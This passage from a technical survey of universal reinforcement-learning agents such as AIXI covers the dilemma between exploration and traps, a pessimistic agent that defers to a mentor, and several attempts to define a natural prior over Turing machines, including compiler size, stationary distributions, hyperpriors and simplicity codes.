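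The two kinds of exploration also have different drawbacks. Suppose we add an arm that gives no reward but displays the number of the best arm. Pulling it would provide about 6.6 bits of information and forgo one step's reward, so BayesExp would pull it as soon as its threshold allowed. Thompson sampling would never pull it, because the best policy in every bandit immediately pulls the arm with reward 1. But an information-seeking agent may spend its exploration phases learning facts that don't affect reward, whereas Thompson sampling tries only policies that would be best in some environment.

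Leike's example favours the Bayesian agent because it measures performance with the agent's own prior. Exploration protects against a bad prior. In the class of 100 bandits, Thompson sampling gives up 50 units of reward for protection it doesn't need, while in the dogmatic example it gives up about 2,600 and avoids an unlimited loss. A designer who knew which case applied could correct the prior instead.

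### Regret and traps

These losses are examples of regret, which is the best policy's expected total undiscounted reward over the first m steps minus the agent's. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to zero, and in this sense the agent has learned its task.

No agent can guarantee this in general environments. In the earlier pair of worlds, the first lever pulled leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and the levers are swapped between the worlds. Pulling the wrong lever first gives a regret of m, which later exploration cannot reduce, and pulling the right one gives 0. If the agent pulls lever A first with probability p, its regret is pm in one world and (1 − p)m in the other, so it is at least m/2 in one of them.

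Leike shows that the guarantee becomes possible in a recoverable environment. In such an environment, an agent that switches to the best policy after a long period of bad actions can expect nearly the same value as if it had followed that policy from the start, and the difference goes to zero over time. If the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than time, asymptotic optimality in mean implies that regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, m. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it learns in every recoverable environment under these conditions.

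Whether an environment counts as recoverable depends partly on the discount weights. Suppose an agent needs ten steps without reward to recover from any mistake. With weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, it loses 65 percent of its remaining discounted reward during those steps, no matter how late it makes the mistake. With weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, it loses about 5 percent at step 10,000 and 0.5 percent at step 1,000,000.

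If the environment isn't recoverable, asymptotic optimality can be worthless. The shortfall counts only what the agent can still achieve, so it is 0 once the agent is in hell. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* concedes that an agent that destroys itself at the first step is asymptotically optimal but "not very useful". Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

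The two-armed bandit shows how misleading the standard can be. Arm A gives a reward of 0.3, and arm B either gives 0.9 or is a trap that ends all reward.

| Behaviour | If B pays 0.9 | If B is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.3 per step, not optimal | 0.3 per step, optimal |
| Try B and keep to the better arm if possible | 0.9 per step in the long run, optimal | 0 per step in the long run, optimal |

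To be asymptotically optimal in both cases, the agent must try B, however likely B is to be a trap. If it instead maximised expected reward over a long life, it would try B only when the probability of a trap was below 2/3.

Thompson sampling eventually tries B even if a trap is almost certain. If the agent gives the trap a probability of 0.99, it draws the harmless case about once in 100 draws, and its experience with A never changes those odds. If the trap is real, the agent therefore falls into it with probability one. BayesExp also tries B once its threshold has dropped below 0.08 bits. The exploration that lets both agents correct a false belief that B is a trap also leads them into B when the belief is true.

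Leike sums up the dilemma by saying that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. The agent can't rule out that a dangerous-looking action leads to something valuable, so to be asymptotically optimal it has to try the action.

### Destruction and incapacitation

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a theorem about this dilemma in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). Under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with random outcomes, is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability one.

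The assumption is roughly that the agent can't secure almost the maximum reward forever. If it could, no alternative would be worth investigating. When it can't, then for any course of action it hasn't tried recently, some computable environment fits everything it has seen and gives more reward for that action. The guarantee must hold in that environment too, so the agent has to keep trying everything it can. For example, a robot that works near a cliff must eventually step off it, unless something happens first that prevents it from reaching the edge.

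This result applies to every agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, and it doesn't require a long horizon or an unlucky prior. It doesn't establish how soon the disaster occurs, though. An agent might work well for a very long time before it tries a fatal action, particularly if it explores rarely. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to making asymptotic optimality a design goal, but weaker evidence about how a given exploring agent would behave over a limited period.

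It also makes AIXI's failure to explore seem less of a flaw, since an agent that stops exploring may survive. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why it didn't recommend Bayes-optimality over asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that little can be said in general about how much a Bayesian agent explores, because that depends on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. He agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent makes a better trade-off between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but this doesn't show that it makes the right trade-off.

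### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter responded to the danger of exploration with an agent that prefers caution, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). This agent has a mentor, which could be a human or a policy already known to be safe, and it can let the mentor choose an action in its place. When it acts for itself, it evaluates its options as follows:

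1. Rank the environments by their current weights.
2. Starting from the top, keep just enough environments for their weights to add up to a chosen level β.
3. Judge each policy by its lowest value in any of these environments, and prefer the policy for which this value is highest.

Suppose the agent assigns weight 0.95 to arm B yielding a reward of 0.9 and 0.05 to B being a trap. A Bayesian agent values B at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and A at 0.3, so it pulls B. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 does the same, because it considers only the harmless case. With β = 0.99, it considers both cases and values B at its worst case of 0, so it prefers A.

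Pessimism alone would leave this agent stuck on A, as a dogmatic prior would, so the agent relies on the mentor to explore. If the mentor takes a turn and pulls B for a reward of 0.9, the agent rules out the trap and switches to B. If the mentor knows that B is a trap and avoids it, the agent avoids it too.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of a sufficiently pessimistic agent eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's with high probability, while the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove, under an assumption about the class of environments, that such an agent is unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, and the designers don't need to list the events they are worried about.

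The guarantee does not ensure that the agent will find the best policy. If B is harmless but the mentor never pulls it, the agent may earn 0.3 per step forever and still meet the guarantee. Accepting this limit is reasonable where mistakes are irreversible and a competent mentor is available, but the guarantee is much less useful where nobody knows how to do the task well.

The choice of prior still matters for a pessimistic agent. The argument works only if the true environment stays among those the agent considers. The chance that its weight ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting weight w(μ) is at most δ, so setting the pessimism level β to 1 − δ × w(μ) keeps it in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and w(μ) = 0.01, this gives β = 0.9995. If someone has moved 99 percent of the prior weight to punishing environments, w(μ) falls to 0.0001, and the same assurance requires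 β = 0.999995. A designer who doesn't know the true environment can't calculate the right level and has to choose a high β to be safe. A higher β makes the agent consider more ways an untried action could go wrong, and leaves more of the exploring to the mentor.

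## Attempts to single out a natural prior

Exploration, optimism and pessimism change how an agent acts on its prior. We could instead give the agent a better prior. Every bad prior so far came from a machine designed to cause trouble, so an ordinary machine might avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural, and they hope their negative results will guide the search for a natural one. To do that search, we need a definition of "natural" that excludes these machines without assuming which machine is natural.

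### Why an ordinary machine seems safe

Suppose the agent considers only two worlds: the harmless two-armed bandit, in which arm A pays 0.3 and arm B pays 0.9, and its punishing copy. The agent stays with A only if the harmless world has probability below 1/3, so the copy must have more than twice the harmless world's weight. If the weights are 2^(−program length), the copy's program must be at least two bits shorter.

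In an ordinary programming language, we would expect the copy's program to be longer, because it has to do everything the harmless program does on arm A and also check each action and stop the reward after a pull of B. If the additional instructions take 50 bits, the harmless world outweighs its copy by about 10^15 to 1, and the agent tries B. A similar number of bits would describe a world in which a pull of B brings reward 1 forever, so the remaining risk of losing reward by pulling B is roughly offset by the chance of gaining it.

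Stuart Armstrong, whose 2015 post started the forum discussion of the dogmatic prior, suggested that an ordinary language such as C++ should avoid the problem if nobody adds anything odd to it. Another reader thought only a language designed to cause the problem would do so. Armstrong shared the instinct but pointed out that it wasn't a proof. *From AGI to ASI* takes a similar view when it calls the preference for simple environments well motivated.

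The weak point in this argument is that the choice of machine determines which instructions count as "additional". On the dogmatic machine, the punishing world is the default, and a program needs additional instructions to remove the punishment.

### Compiler size

Compiler size is the length in bits of the shortest compiler that lets one universal machine run another's programs. Let U be a reference machine and U′ the machine that a designer proposes for the prior. Hutter suggested in 2005 that the compiler for U′ on U should be short. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring a short compiler for U on U′. Both requirements aim to limit how strongly a designer can favour an odd environment. For example, if U′ has a one-bit program for a very complicated environment, a compiler for U′ on U has to describe that environment in full.

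For the two bad machines, Leike and Hutter give these upper bounds:

| Prior | Bits needed to run U′ on U | Bits needed to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, with policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K is the length of the shortest description on U, so K(π) is small if the policy π is easy to describe. "Do nothing" is easy to describe, and so are the numbers 0.01 and one million. Requiring a short compiler on U therefore excludes neither machine in general, but it does tend to exclude a machine built around a policy with no short description, such as a long table of random actions.

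The reverse requirement excludes the indifference machine whenever the agent's lifetime is long, because a lifetime of a million steps can require a million bits. It hardly affects the dogmatic machine, since 7 bits are enough for ε = 0.01, where −log₂ ε is about 6.6.

We can build such a machine directly. It reads seven bits, and if they are all 0, it runs the rest of the program on U. After any other seven bits, it runs the punishing environment. The ordinary mixture then has a weight of 1/128 and the punishing environment has 127/128, so leaving π is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008. (The earlier figure of 7.6 bits came from weights that add up to only about one half.)

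A limit below 7 bits would weaken the threat but not remove it. With a one-bit compiler, the ordinary mixture and the punishing environment each have half the weight. If arm A gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.9, trying B has an expected value of only 0.45, so the agent still never tries it. Such a strict limit would also exclude almost every useful machine, since an interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes thousands of bits or more. A limit of 1,000 bits would admit dogmatic machines with ε as small as 2^(−1,000). No limit would exclude the machine behind the Gödel prior, because it runs U's programs with no additional bits.

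Compiler size also measures only the distance between U′ and U. If the designer takes the dogmatic machine as the reference, that machine passes the test with a compiler of length zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the test only replaces the choice of UTM with the choice of a reference machine.

### Machines that simulate each other

We wouldn't need a reference machine if we could rank all machines by comparing them with each other. Markus Müller tried to do this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). Leike and Hutter describe the attempt as remarkable but unsuccessful.

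Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. His example uses a string s of a million random bits. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). A strange machine can print s after reading a single 0, which gives s a weight above one half. The strange machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one.

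He turns this into a random walk over universal machines. After a machine reads one bit of input, it processes the rest as some other machine would. For example, the strange machine becomes the ordinary one after reading a 1, but after reading a 0 it can only print s, so it is no longer universal. Each step of the walk chooses the next bit by a coin flip, unless one bit leads to a machine that isn't universal, in which case it takes the other bit.

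Each machine's natural weight would be the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk moved from the strange one to the ordinary one with probability 0.5 per step and back with probability 0.001. It would spend about 0.2 percent of its time at the strange machine. These weights form a stationary distribution, meaning that another step of the walk leaves them unchanged. Averaging over machines with such weights would give a single prior that doesn't depend on any choice of machine.

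Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, each very likely to lead to the next. Each machine is universal because it can also lead back to a fixed reference machine, but the chance of this shrinks quickly along the series. If the chances of leaving the series were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, a random walk that reached M₁ would have a 58 percent chance of staying in it forever. The walk therefore eventually drifts away from every machine and, in the long run, spends a zero share of its time at each one. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

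He also gives a more general reason for the failure, which is that machines imitate each other exactly as before if we rename all their outputs. For example, for every machine there is another that prints 13 whenever the first would print 16, and 16 whenever it would print 13. A stationary distribution would have to give a machine and its renamed version equal weight. There are infinitely many ways to rename outputs, so infinitely many machines would have the same positive weight, and the total would be infinite. This symmetry counts against the view of one reader in the 2015 forum discussion, who believed in a single true measure of complexity, on which 16 would probably be simpler than 13 because 16 is 2^(2^2).

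Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. But renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set gives another set that works just as well, so someone still has to choose between them.

Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet this ambiguity. Excluding complicated renamings would require a measure of complexity, which is what Müller was trying to define. For an agent, the names of rewards have a fixed meaning, because a reward of 1 is better than a reward of 0, but the names of actions and observations don't. The symmetric prior for measuring intelligence deliberately gives each environment the same weight as its counterpart with reversed rewards.

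### Averaging over all machines

If comparing machines doesn't yield weights for them, a designer can choose the weights by hand. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Nathan Young calls such weights a hyperprior and proves that averaging the machines' priors with them gives a prior in the same class as those from single UTMs.

One half of the proof shows that every average of universal mixtures is a universal mixture. Suppose a hyperprior gives two machines a weight of 0.5 each, and an environment has weight 0.2 under one machine and 0.04 under the other. The environment's weight in the average is then 0.12. An average of positive weights is always positive, so every environment keeps a positive weight.

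The other half shows that every universal mixture ξ is also an average over all UTMs, with a positive weight on each. The hyperprior puts almost all its weight on one machine and spreads the rest over the others. That machine's prior differs slightly from ξ, by just enough to cancel the effect of the others on the average. Young proves this for sequence predictors, but the argument uses only properties that mixtures of environments also have. A dogmatic prior is therefore also an average over all UTMs for some hyperprior.

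Averaging can still protect an agent against one bad machine. Suppose the hyperprior divides its weight between the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 and an ordinary one, and both make the same correct forecasts for arm A of the bandit. With rewards of 0.3 for A and 0.9 for the other arm, the agent stays with A only if the dogmatic machine has more than about 67 percent of the weight. A designer who spread the weight over many ordinary programming languages would probably be safe, but would have to decide which languages are ordinary, and averaging was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

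*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also uses data to update the weights on machines. If a dataset comes from a source with weight h in the hyperprior, the predictor's total excess error is less than −log₂ h bits. For h = 0.001, the error is less than 10 bits, however large the dataset is.

The agent's own experience may not improve its hyperprior in the same way. While the agent pulls only arm A, the dogmatic and ordinary machines make identical predictions, so their weights don't change. Records of other agents that pulled B could shift the weights, provided the prior treats those agents' results as evidence about what this agent would get from B.

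Young calls the theorem a partial answer to Hutter's 2009 question of how to identify natural Turing machines. If some class of universal priors is especially good for induction, its definition has to restrict the weights on machines, because allowing arbitrary weights produces the full class again.

### Simplicity under a suitable code

The defence of an ordinary machine is that it favours simple worlds and the dogmatic machine doesn't. Bennett (2026), in *The Wrong Razor*, argues that a preference for simplicity can't separate good priors from bad ones. He shows that for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior with only positive weights is a simplicity prior, to within a factor of two, under some code for describing the hypotheses.

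Each hypothesis can have a code word whose length is −log₂ of its weight, rounded up to a whole number of bits. For a weight of 0.3, −log₂ 0.3 is about 1.74, so the code word has 2 bits. A simplicity prior then gives the hypothesis a weight of 2^(−2) = 0.25. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so the new weight is always more than half the original.

| Hypothesis | Weight in the prior | Code word | Weight from code length |
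|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1100 | 0.0625 |

No code word in the table is the beginning of another, so a machine can detect where each one ends. Such a code exists whenever the weights from the code lengths add up to at most 1. They always do, because each is no larger than the original weight.

The same method turns a dogmatic prior into a simplicity prior. If the punishing copy of the bandit has weight 0.99 and the harmless bandit has weight 0.01, the copy gets a 1-bit code word and the harmless bandit gets a 7-bit one. The odds in favour of the copy fall from 99:1 to 64:1, and trying B is worth about 0.014, still far less than the 0.3 from A.

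A factor of two matters in closer cases. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, and lever B gives 1 in a rich world with weight 0.55 and nothing ever again in a poor world with weight 0.45. Under these weights, B is worth 0.55, so the agent pulls A. Code lengths of 1 and 2 bits raise the rich world's probability to 2/3, so the agent pulls B.

Bennett's result covers finite sets and lets us choose the code after seeing the prior. An exact version holds for universal priors over sequences. As *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* recounts, Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved that feeding coin flips to UTMs produces exactly the class of universal mixtures. So every universal prior, however oddly it distributes weight, favours short programs on some machine.

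As an alternative, Bennett proposes preferring the "weakest" correct policy. Weakness measures how many further commitments remain compatible with a correct policy, given the agent's body and its present state. Suppose two policies meet every requirement so far, and ten more might come up. One policy is compatible with six of the ten and the other with three. If one of the ten comes up at random, the weaker policy succeeds with probability 0.6 and the stronger with 0.3, regardless of how long their descriptions are. Recoding the policies doesn't change these counts.

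According to Bennett, this choice is Bayes-optimal if the unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change their probabilities. Exchangeability is also an assumption about the world. If one requirement has a probability of 0.99 and only the stronger policy meets it, the stronger policy is better. Weakness therefore removes the dependence on a code but still requires a prior judgement about what is likely to happen. Bennett's proposal comes from a recent single-author conference paper, so weakness is for now one candidate for a new standard, not an established replacement for AIXI.

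### Agreeing on a machine, or doing without one

Some work on prediction settles the choice of prior by agreement. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) supposes that everyone adopts a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would pick without negotiating because it stands out. People could still write programs in their favourite languages, but each person's interpreter would count as information they bring along, and the error bounds would increase to account for it. The paper considers the exact choice of machine unimportant, provided the machine also has short programs for a few devices used in the proofs.

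Separating the machine from such information makes it easier to say what is wrong with an agent's dogmatic prior. The prior is equivalent to an ordinary machine plus the claim that deviating from the policy π is deadly, and nobody has evidence for that claim. If people agreed on a reference machine, they could see that the claim had been added, but their agreement wouldn't make the machine's own weighting of environments correct.

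Another approach is to accept only results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice in the mathematics of program length and adopts it for its own theory. The approach works for theorems about prediction because changing the machine changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor.

Few claims about AIXI would survive this rule. With a finite lifetime, each deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, so no prediction about the agent's choices holds for every machine. With an infinite lifetime, a few results still hold, including that every AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy. The argument that AIXI is incomputable also shows that it can't go on earning nothing forever in a deterministic computable environment if another course of action would always be worth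 at least some fixed amount. Neither result guarantees that an agent earning a mediocre reward will look for a better one.

Leike and Hutter credit their view of AIXI as a relative theory to a 2014 paper by Sunehag and Hutter. This view resembles what many philosophers already say about Bayesian reasoning. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes an established view that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes' rule but doesn't dictate the prior. The prior expresses assumptions about the world that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Choosing a machine for AIXI then means making such assumptions, and a designer has to defend them like any others.

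### A dilemma about convergence

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that two replies to objections against Solomonoff's method conflict. Defenders usually give these replies separately. They answer the objection that the prior depends on a machine by saying that predictors with different machines come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the objection that no program can compute the prior by saying that computable approximations exist. According to Neth, the replies conflict because these approximations don't always come to agree.

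The reason comes from Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction. As Sterkenburg presents it, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor P, we can write a program that runs P before each bit and then outputs a bit to which P gives a probability of at most 50 percent. If P gives the next bit a 70 percent chance of being 1, the program outputs 0. The resulting sequence is computable, but P never gives the correct next bit a probability above 50 percent.

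Let Q be another computable predictor that includes this sequence among its hypotheses. Q learns the sequence and becomes almost certain of each next bit, while P still gives that bit a probability of at most 50 percent, so their predictions never converge even though both receive the same data. Letting P spend more computing time on each successive bit doesn't help, because the result is still a single computable predictor, and we can build a sequence against it in the same way.

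So the exact priors come to agree but are incomputable, and their computable approximations may disagree forever. Sterkenburg reaches a related conclusion about Solomonoff's approach, which aims to learn every computable pattern and also be computable in some reasonable sense. A more general version of Putnam's argument shows that it cannot do both.

For universal agents, the assurance that data will bring different priors into agreement already covered only the actions the agent takes. Neth's dilemma suggests that a computable agent may lose part of this assurance too, so two approximate agents could disagree forever about what follows from the same policy. The choice of approximation therefore also affects behaviour. The dilemma doesn't show that such disagreements are common, since the sequence that defeats P depends on P's own forecasts.

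### The right prior or a learning phase

The readers who discussed the dogmatic prior in 2015 disagreed about whether to look for a right prior at all. One concluded that a universal prior isn't good enough for making decisions, and we need to work out which prior is correct, or at least which is right for us. Another denied that a single correct prior exists and instead proposed a phase of pure learning, in which an operator would override the agent's controls and make it take many different actions. If this went on long enough, all universal priors should lead to the same conclusions. But this reader admitted that a ridiculous prior would take extremely long to correct, so a vaguely defined group of good priors would remain.

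A learning phase works well in the two-armed bandit, where a single forced pull of arm B refutes the threat. But the critic asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. For example, a prior might give large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no sensible training would test that belief.

The dogmatic prior allows a similar case. Suppose the learning phase lasts 1,000 steps. The prior's designer can choose an environment that matches the ordinary forecasts for those steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only from step 1,001. The forced actions then provide no evidence against this environment, because it predicts their results as well as the ordinary mixture does. Once the operator hands back control, the agent follows π as long as its expected reward stays above ε. A prior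 based on an ordinary machine gives little weight to such delayed punishment, so a learning phase is better at correcting a reasonable prior than a bad one.

The critic drew much the same conclusion. An agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced, and forced exploration can't fix every bad prior. A learning phase would help only with priors in between, from which the agent reliably reaches a good prior after some exploration. The critic knew of no proposal for such a prior. The proponent answered that even an agent with the right formula for its prior could at first compute it only approximately, so it would still need time to learn.

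Another reader also rejected the idea of a correct prior but thought a reasonable one would do, such as a prior that covers all Lisp programs and favours short ones. If we use it to weigh other priors, even a crazy prior gets some weight, but a little evidence should be enough to move that weight to a better one. This is the same idea as a hyperprior and has the same limit, because a dogmatic agent may never encounter that evidence.

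Armstrong preferred to adjust the rate of exploration, because he thought it might be easier to find a rate that works well with ordinary priors than to ensure that they lead to the right amount of exploration. The critic replied with an example from physics. Suppose two theories fit every observation so far, and an experiment could distinguish between them but would destroy the universe if one of them is true. Nobody should run the experiment if that theory has a probability of one half, but the knowledge might be worth the risk if the probability is low enough. A fixed rate of exploration can't account for this difference, because it doesn't depend on the prior.
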